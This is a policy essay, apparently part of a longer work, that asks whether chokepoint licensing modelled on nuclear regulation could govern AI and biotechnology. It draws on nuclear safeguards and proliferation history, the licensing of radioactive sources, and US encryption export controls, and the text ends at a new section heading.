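# Can licensing at chokepoints govern AI and biotechnology?

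## The argument from nuclear regulation

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can attach conditions to the permit or withdraw it. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear reactor, and since 2023 executives, officials and researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear regulators have an advantage because a bomb needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can find, weigh and lock up. Critics doubt that AI or biotechnology offers anything comparable.

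Governments have other tools besides licences. A reporting duty lets an activity go ahead if whoever does it tells the authority. Liability also lets it go ahead, but makes the person responsible pay for any harm afterwards. A ban forbids the activity. Licensing is slower and more expensive than reporting or liability, because the applicant has to wait and the authority needs staff who understand the application. The usual reason for choosing it anyway is that nobody could pay for some harms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that policymakers often prefer taxes, fines and penalties that follow the harm, except for catastrophes and threats to national security, where no wrongdoer could compensate the victims.

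Regulators can require a licence at different stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes three American agencies as models for AI: the Federal Aviation Administration for certifying products, the Food and Drug Administration for controlling the steps of their development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for requiring accident-prevention features in reactors. Under that proposal, an AI developer would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to release, before starting development.

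A chokepoint is a step or input that nearly everyone pursuing an activity must pass through and that a few parties control. For example, whoever runs the only bridge to an island can count the lorries, inspect them and turn them back, without knowing much about life on the island. This control weakens once people can reach the island another way, such as by boat. A chokepoint lets a licensing authority post its staff there instead of searching for everyone who might be breaking the rule.

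### The argument and its missing premise

The case against copying nuclear regulation runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear licensing works because its inputs are scarce, visible and concentrated in few hands.
2. Software and biology have no such inputs.
3. So licensing copied from nuclear regulation will fail for AI and biotechnology.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have had the means to build or acquire them, but only ten have done so, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Secrecy cannot explain much of this, because a leaked nuclear secret cannot be recovered and a determined research programme can reach the same knowledge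 independently. Governments therefore concentrated on things they could watch: fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Treaties and alliances also mattered, so the count of ten doesn't measure the effect of material controls alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a bomb that anyone could make from household materials suggests how different the outcome might have been if the materials had been easy to get.

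Even so, the conclusion does not follow. Scarce inputs may explain why nuclear licensing works, but the argument also assumes that licensing fails wherever such inputs are missing, which is false as a general claim. The FDA licenses new medicines and the FAA licenses airliners, though neither product requires a scarce mineral. Manufacturers apply because they want to sell openly in a large market, while someone making methamphetamine does not apply. Licensing without a scarce input can therefore govern firms that need lawful customers, but it does much less about people who don't, and in AI and biotechnology there is reason to worry about both groups.

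The second premise is also too broad. Software runs on hardware, and genetic engineers work with cells and other physical materials. Whether any of these could serve as a chokepoint, as uranium does, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by stage of the work.

### Where the argument came from

People compared AI to nuclear technology before ChatGPT, but in 2023 the comparisons turned into proposals for institutions. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. Vermeer notes that Altman also suggested a body like the IAEA. The NRC licenses companies in one country, whereas the IAEA issues no licences and uses accounting, monitoring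 and inspection, which it calls safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An objection to an international inspectorate for AI may therefore not apply to a national licensing office.

Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023) brought biology into the same argument with *The Coming Wave*, a book that treats AI and synthetic biology (the design or redesign of organisms) as a single wave of technology. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was by then running another, Inflection AI; Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. The book's subject is containment, defined as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down a technology. They argue that almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread. They expect this wave to be harder to contain than earlier ones because its technologies have uses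 everywhere, improve very fast, let small actors have large effects, and act with growing autonomy. They add that rivalry between states, the prospect of enormous profits and an open research culture also make containment harder. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", but a later one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible" and is followed by ten steps towards containment.

The third of Suleyman's ten steps uses chokepoints for a modest purpose. He wants to slow AI down, perhaps with export controls, because "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". Mitcham and Fuchs quote this line in *AI's Wave* (2024), their review for Issues in Science and Technology. They find many of the steps naive and ask whether any nation or international body could even detect a dangerous AI project that had escaped control. That is a fair question about the steps that require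 a treaty, but it has less force against the plan to buy time, which could work even if some projects went undetected.

Suleyman modelled his licensing proposal on aviation rather than nuclear regulation. In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an interview with Axios, he called for governments to license powerful AI systems and pointed to aircraft, which he thought "unbelievably safe" thanks to "an extremely strict licensing regime". In the same week, Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*, reported that Suleyman wanted Washington to use Nvidia's position to make other countries accept rules on AI. The chokepoint would serve as leverage, with chip sales continuing on condition that buyers followed the rules.

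The fullest recent case against the argument from nuclear regulation is AI Frontiers' essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025). It rests on three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Second, AI has no input that its holders can keep from others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, competitors can learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the strategic value of AI increases by degrees, whereas even a crude old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. The essay compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

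The point about continuous value also supports controls on AI. A regime that keeps a rival a year behind in AI has achieved something even if it stops nobody, whereas a nuclear regime that lets one bomb through has largely failed if a single bomb changes everything. The essay acknowledges that export controls give the controlling country time before others catch up. It also lists the FDA, which is a licensing agency, and the International Civil Aviation Organization among better models for AI. Its argument is therefore against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a technology out of most hands by withholding an input, and not against licensing in general.

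Defenders of the comparison reply that AI does have a large physical footprint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prints a photograph of an Amazon data-centre campus, designed for 960 megawatts, beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, and says that outsiders can detect and monitor both. The paper treats chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. Klyman and Piliero agree that bombs and advanced AI models both require finite physical inputs, and that a few countries hold most of the relevant computing power. But they argue that AI lacks a line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so an agreement can permit the reactor and forbid those two activities. An AI system that helps one chemist find a drug, however, could help another make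 a neurotoxin. No one can recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

### Physical and nonphysical assets

Vermeer offers a way to sort these disagreements. He compares how governments and scientists handled four technologies, and finds that effective regimes tend to concentrate on physical assets. Controls on nonphysical ones, such as knowledge, algorithms and software, are often necessary but rarely enough. Part of his assessment comes to this:

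| Technology | Does it threaten safety or security? | Is it hard for newcomers to develop? | Does it have physical assets that governments can control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

If Vermeer is right, the second premise holds for encryption and fails for genetic engineering, where the work nearly always involves cell cultures, human subjects or other physical entities already under strict rules. But Vermeer's entry for genetic engineering describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists agreed to restrict experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and it deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons. The "yes" it gives for 1970s laboratories may not hold for customers who order DNA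 by post.

Vermeer's answer for AI depends on how dangerous it is and what it takes to develop. If dangerous AI requires great resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear model may suit it. If AI turns out to pose little risk, the loose, privately led governance used for the internet would be enough. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop on general-purpose computers, aggressive controls might repeat the failures of encryption policy. He would then look to genetic engineering, where much of the governance came from shared norms among researchers.

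The nuclear analogy may be worth studying even though it is imperfect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Scholars heavily criticize the idea of an "IAEA for AI", citing the agency's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of anything like the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Scholars of domestic safety regulation, who study the NRC and the FAA, are much more hopeful.

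Hatz's central finding is that a comparison with nuclear policy can be useful even when it shows that a policy would not work for AI, because it can also show why. Several researchers turned to hardware because they saw how badly nuclear-style verification fits software. Her other main example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance, and a chokepoint that one country controls may look much the same to its rivals today. Hatz's sample tilts towards people who found nuclear history useful, since she left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations. Her reasoning does not depend on the sample, though, because learning which property was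 missing is useful whenever a policy fails to transfer.

### Six tests for a chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make an input governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. The critics' objections supply two more. Put as questions about any input, the six tests are these:

1. Can an outsider detect it? A large data centre takes up land and draws a great deal of power. A copied file does neither.
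2. Can its holder withhold it? While one person uses a chip to its full capacity, nobody else can. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, readers can copy it at almost no cost.
3. Can an authority count it? Chips come in numbers and with measurable speeds, so a rule can set a threshold. Scientific talent is much harder to measure.
4. Do only a few parties supply it?
5. Does it lack substitutes? This is where the AI Frontiers essay presses hardest, because a control raises the reward for finding another route.
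6. Can an authority control it and still spare ordinary uses? Klyman and Piliero's missing line between peaceful and harmful AI is an objection of this kind.

Sastry and colleagues rate computing power, or compute, high on each of their four properties, and rate algorithms low on detection and exclusion and medium on the other two. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. They also estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A rule confined to those chips would leave nearly all computing alone and so place little burden on ordinary users. It would also miss any dangerous model that someone could train on ordinary hardware, so narrowing a rule may improve its result on the sixth test but weaken its result on the fifth.

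Answers to the fifth test are the most likely to change. Chip designs and algorithms improve all the time, so the inputs to AI can become easier to replace in a way that uranium does not. Any assessment of an AI chokepoint therefore needs to include its date.

### Three aims

The word "fail" in the argument's conclusion is still unclear, because a licence can serve at least three aims. It can prevent someone from ever getting a capability, delay them, or let the authority know who is doing what so that it can respond.

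Prevention is the most demanding goal. It requires an input that has no substitute, now or later, and that its holders can withhold from everyone dangerous. Even nuclear regulation does not always achieve it. Inspectors and diplomats pay close attention to "breakout time", a measure of delay that Sastry and colleagues explain as the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

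Licensing requires less of an authority when its purpose is visibility rather than denying access. The authority must be able to detect and count the input, but it need not be able to withhold it from anyone, and substitutes do harm only when people switch to them undetected. Even an applicant who easily obtains a licence has given the regulator information. If a government wants only that information, a reporting duty may be a less burdensome way to get it, and the case for a licence has to rest on the power to refuse.

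Much of the dispute over AI is about how valuable it is to delay a capability that controls cannot prevent. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, expect progress in hardware and software to erode many such controls. They suggest that the controls may determine when and to whom a capability becomes available, but not whether it does. The critics at AI Frontiers describe export controls in nearly the same terms, but the two groups differ over how to use the delay. Sastry and colleagues would use it to build defences against systems that will later run on uncontrolled hardware. The AI Frontiers critics leave the choice open and mention commercial and strategic options, namely extending a technological lead or capturing more of the market.

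## Nuclear material and the plants that make it

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs in nature in useful amounts. Enrichment plants make the enriched uranium, and reprocessing plants extract the plutonium from used reactor fuel. Governments built their controls around these plants and the material they produce.

### From ore to weapons material

Uranium ore is fairly common, and companies mine it on several continents. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which cannot. Natural uranium is therefore useless for a bomb, so inspectors largely leave the mines alone. Under a standard agreement, the IAEA's full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

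Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, often thousands of them, which gradually separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of those seven, it has to remove about 845 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent. Removing roughly 145 more brings the uranium to 60 per cent, and removing only about four more brings it to 90 per cent. A country that can make its own reactor fuel can therefore do most of the work of making bomb material, and the same kind of machine can do the rest.

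Reactors make plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel, which is so radioactive that it would kill anyone who handled it without shielding. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel behind thick concrete walls and separates the plutonium chemically. A country that runs reactors but doesn't reprocess their fuel has plutonium that it cannot use in a bomb.

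About thirty countries run nuclear power stations. Little more than a dozen enrich uranium, and fewer still separate plutonium. Large reactors are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. Enrichment plants used to be conspicuous too. Those the United States built in the 1940s covered many hectares and used as much electricity as a large city. Enrichment equipment is still rare, but centrifuge plants are easier to hide because they need far less space and power. Iran built one, Fordow, inside a mountain.

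### Licences, inspections and export controls

People who want to copy "nuclear regulation" may mean any of several systems. In the United States, the NRC licenses reactors and the possession of nuclear materials. Its staff judge whether a reactor is safe, and can later inspect the plant and order changes. This protects Americans from accidents and theft, but doesn't stop another country from building a bomb. Licensing also depends on expert staff. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the NRC has struggled to hire and keep the people it needs to license advanced reactors.

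The IAEA works under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. States declare their material, inspectors check the declarations, and the agency's board can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA says that safeguards are meant to deter violations through the risk of early detection, and that absolute assurance is impossible.

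Safeguards also exclude some nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the inspections in 2024, the five recognised weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily at selected facilities, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept them only on particular items. Even a state with a full safeguards agreement may remove material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

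The governments of supplying countries control nuclear exports, and each issues its own export licences. In 1971 a group of NPT members, now known as the Zangger Committee, began to draw up a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specialised equipment. A member may export an item on the list only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on the material involved. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines also cover related technology and, since 1992, dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The IAEA belongs to neither group. In the United States, the NRC issues the export licences for reactors and nuclear material, which may be one reason why people confuse the systems.

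Domestic licensing, IAEA safeguards and export controls depend on one another. A state that licenses everyone who holds nuclear material knows what to declare to the IAEA, and exporters can insist on safeguards because there are inspectors to apply them.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have gone much further than any of this. Its international authority would have run every dangerous nuclear activity and controlled the raw materials, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Inspection would have been simple, because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal. Hatz cites research that attributes the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Under the NPT, states kept their plants and accepted inspectors, who therefore have to distinguish between lawful and unlawful use of the same equipment.

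### Counting plutonium

Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived or was produced, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock at the end:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and finds 115 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 120 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for.

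At a power station, the plutonium sits inside numbered fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count the assemblies and expect the total to match the records exactly. A reprocessing plant is harder to check because it handles plutonium as liquids and powders. Some of it sticks to pipes, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore expects such plants to report some difference between the recorded and measured amounts even when nobody has taken anything.

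The size of the error matters because it can reach what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium in a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 8 kg.

Suppose the standard error of the whole balance is 8 kg and the errors follow a normal distribution. If inspectors accept a false alarm in only one out of twenty years without theft, they must ignore any difference below about 13 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about one time in four. For inspectors to catch 95 per cent of such thefts at the same rate of false alarms, the plant would have to cut its standard error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.3 per cent of what it handles. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras,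 analyse samples and check stocks during the year.

How often they need to visit depends partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs for the conversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
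| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These thresholds are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can be made with less than 8 kg of plutonium, and that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, he argues, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. Member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, so they have a reason to keep the current threshold.

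### Iraq, North Korea and the Khan network

Material accounting covers only the material inspectors know about, which is a more basic weakness than measurement error. Iraq belonged to the NPT and allowed the IAEA to inspect its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme elsewhere in the country. Iraqi engineers had built, among other things, electromagnetic separators of a kind the United States had used in the 1940s and later described publicly. Exporters watching for centrifuge parts could easily miss a programme based on such an old method.

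The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures needed extra legal authority, which states can grant by accepting the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, the manufacture of nuclear equipment and other activities that ordinary safeguards miss, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. The IAEA can then conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999, for one state. But no state has to accept the protocol, and states that are hiding nuclear activities have the least reason to accept it.

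In North Korea, the accounting exposed a discrepancy. The government told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but inspectors' samples indicated several operations and therefore more plutonium. When the inspectors asked to visit two further sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed and the government expelled the inspectors. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning but could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea without unacceptable consequences.

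Abdul Qadeer Khan's network exposed the weakness of export controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan, which used them to build its own enrichment plant. From the 1980s he sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen in several countries, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for the Libyan order. The export rules were based on the assumption that a few industrial countries made such parts. Khan showed that an ordinary precision workshop could make many of them from drawings, often without its staff knowing what they were for.

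Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing officers, eventually broke up Khan's network. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. The Security Council then required every state, not just members of the suppliers' groups, to adopt export controls. The earlier controls had probably still made Khan's business slower and more expensive. Libya had spent years buying parts and still had no working enrichment plant.

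### Iran and the use of force

Iran began its enrichment programme with designs and parts from Khan. It says its programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent under close inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent.

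By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has similarly warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month.

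They have not done so since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, but Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium. There may also be a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

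The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its fieldwork in Iran because of the conflict, and at the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had just inspected the Bushehr nuclear power station, but had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material at the bombed sites, which means it can no longer connect its old measurements to what is there now. If inspectors return, they will have to work out from scratch how much uranium exists.

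Diplomacy that same month seemed to offer a way to bring inspectors back. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a memorandum that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. Agence France-Presse's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reports the US announcement that Iran had agreed to their return. By late November, inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites, and they had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

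The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also raised the issue of the confidentiality of IAEA information after Washington offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, China and Russia demand credible assurances against new attacks before full inspections resume, according to a report by Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end*, 2026).

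Iran has an interest in keeping its stockpile hidden, so its explanation deserves some suspicion. But the problem it describes is real, because a government that tells inspectors where its plants are may also be helping an enemy choose targets. Other governments will have noticed this. The bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also left inspectors unable to track material that needs little further enrichment. As a result, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how far the country is from a bomb.

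### Why so few countries have the bomb

President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states, and the outcome was ten. The difference does not measure the regime's success, because Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avert, not what would have happened without controls. Nobody can observe a world without controls, but the histories of particular countries give some idea of what the controls contributed.

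Controls on nuclear material and plants explain little about why Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons. All three have had enrichment plants at home and the industry to build weapons. They also have American protection and would lose a great deal by breaking the NPT. Sweden, which was not a formal American ally, explored building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s but gave up, partly because of the cost and partly because public opinion had turned against it. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, so a shortage of material cannot have been why it gave them up.

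Controls mattered more for countries that wanted a bomb but could not make everything themselves. Libya is the clearest example. In South Korea, export controls worked together with an alliance. The government agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, then cancelled the purchase under pressure from the United States, which was also defending the country. The United States could object to a specific purchase before South Korea had any plutonium. It might have failed if it had had less influence or had learned of the project ten years later.

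Cost alone has not been much of a barrier to building nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea were poor when they built theirs, though North Korea's people endured sanctions and isolation as well as the expense. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated proliferation, even though it also produced important parts of today's controls.

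The controls also required political agreement. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from anyone else. On this evidence, alliances and norms probably account for most of the countries that never seriously tried to build a bomb. Material controls explain more about why determined countries took so long and why others usually discovered their efforts.

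### Licensing radioactive sources

Nuclear licensing also covers radioactive sources, which have no good chokepoint. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, and companies use them in industrial equipment and to sterilise medical instruments. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could scatter the material with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The NRC and many state governments license the users.

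GAO investigators have repeatedly tested this system by posing as customers. Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007) describes how they obtained a real NRC licence for a bogus business. In 2016, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, the GAO reported that it had applied for licences for three more fictitious businesses and that a state regulator had granted one. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licences and used them to buy material from two American suppliers. They refused the deliveries, so the material went safely back. The NRC replied that the investigators had kept control throughout and that the public had never been in danger. It added that a third order had failed because the forged licence was recognised.

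The 2022 test exposed a flaw in the licensing of such sources that a modest requirement could address. The GAO recommended that sellers check each licence with the authority that issued it. The NRC agreed and drafted a rule, but its commissioners could not reach a decision on it in 2024, and by March 2026 they had taken no further action. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, another GAO report from 2024, found that the NRC had still not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations the GAO had made to it since 2012. The NRC, which also licenses reactors, had left a known gap in its control of smaller and more common sources. A reactor operator cannot use a forged document to escape the NRC's attention, because inspectors know where the reactor is. Control over thousands of ordinary sales depends much more on whether each seller phones to verify the buyer's licence.

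### The six tests

Weapons material does better than radioactive sources on most of the six tests for a chokepoint, but not on all of them:

| Test | Weapons material and its plants | Radioactive sources |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Usually for reactors; less reliably for centrifuge plants | Only at close range |
| Can its holders withhold it? | Yes, until a state builds its own plant | Yes, if sellers check licences |
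| Can an authority count it? | Yes, with an error that matters at large plants | Yes, but the NRC does not centrally track many of the less dangerous ones |
| Do few parties supply it? | Yes | No |
| Does it lack substitutes? | Yes for the material, no for the method of making it | No, since several radioactive materials would serve |
| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | Mostly | With difficulty, because hospitals and industry need the sources |

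The hardest advantage to reproduce in other fields is that nuclear material has no substitute. Iraq turned to an old enrichment method and Khan found new workshops, but every route to a bomb still required kilograms of uranium or plutonium. Better bomb designs can reduce the amount but not eliminate the need for it. Inspectors who miss a secret factory may therefore still find the material it produces, or traces of it.

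Controls on nuclear material can fairly easily avoid restricting ordinary uses, except at enrichment plants, where peaceful and military uses are hardest to tell apart. Governments have argued for decades over who may own these plants.

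## Encryption software and the attempt to license code

Encryption software uses a key, which is a long number, to scramble a message so that only someone with a matching key can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the United States tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by requiring licences to export it. Inspectors could not weigh the software or lock it up, which makes these controls the clearest precedent for licensing AI models.

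The government classed encryption as a munition because armies use it to hide their orders. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and it could read fewer of them as more foreigners used encryption. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), also worried about its use by terrorists and drug smugglers. But banks, hospitals and shops need encryption too.

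### Export licences and key length

Vermeer traces the conflict to the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The NSA tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. An NSA employee also warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the agency began talks with universities in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls.

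Commercial products caused more trouble. Americans could use any encryption at home, but a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Officials relied heavily on key length when deciding whether to grant one, because anyone can break a cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Treatment of mass-market exports |
|---|---|---|
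| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | Allowed after a quick review from 1992 |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | Allowed from the end of 1996 on conditions, which the government dropped in 1998 |
| 128 bits | About 340 trillion trillion trillion | Generally restricted until 2000, with exceptions for customers such as banks |

By the mid-1990s, many organisations besides the NSA could read messages encrypted with 40-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would take about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

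### Zimmermann and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others posted it online, and foreigners were soon using it. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges.

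By then MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book. The export rules restricted the code on a disk but not on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a newer version from thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the program.

President Clinton's administration had tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half, an arrangement known as key escrow. Police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, and few customers wanted a telephone whose keys the American government held.

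Users could also defeat the escrow. Before a call, the chip sent a block of data that police needed to identify the key, but the receiving chip checked this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed. With 65,536 possible checksums, this took less than an hour on average. The call was still encrypted, but police could not use the block to identify the key. Clipper failed commercially, though officials kept seeking other ways to recover keys.

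### The retreat from licensing

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. That December Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies still needed permission to export strong products, and those that wanted to sell 56-bit encryption abroad had to promise to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Commerce also treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the publisher kept foreigners out.

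The government dropped most of these restrictions in January 2000. Companies could now export encryption products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the authorities.

By then the controls were hurting American companies without keeping strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it. Anyone could copy a program for free, and programmers abroad could write their own from published research. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Vermeer finds some evidence that American firms lost significant business to foreign competitors. The growth of online shopping and banking had also given much of American industry a reason to oppose the NSA.

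### Is code speech?

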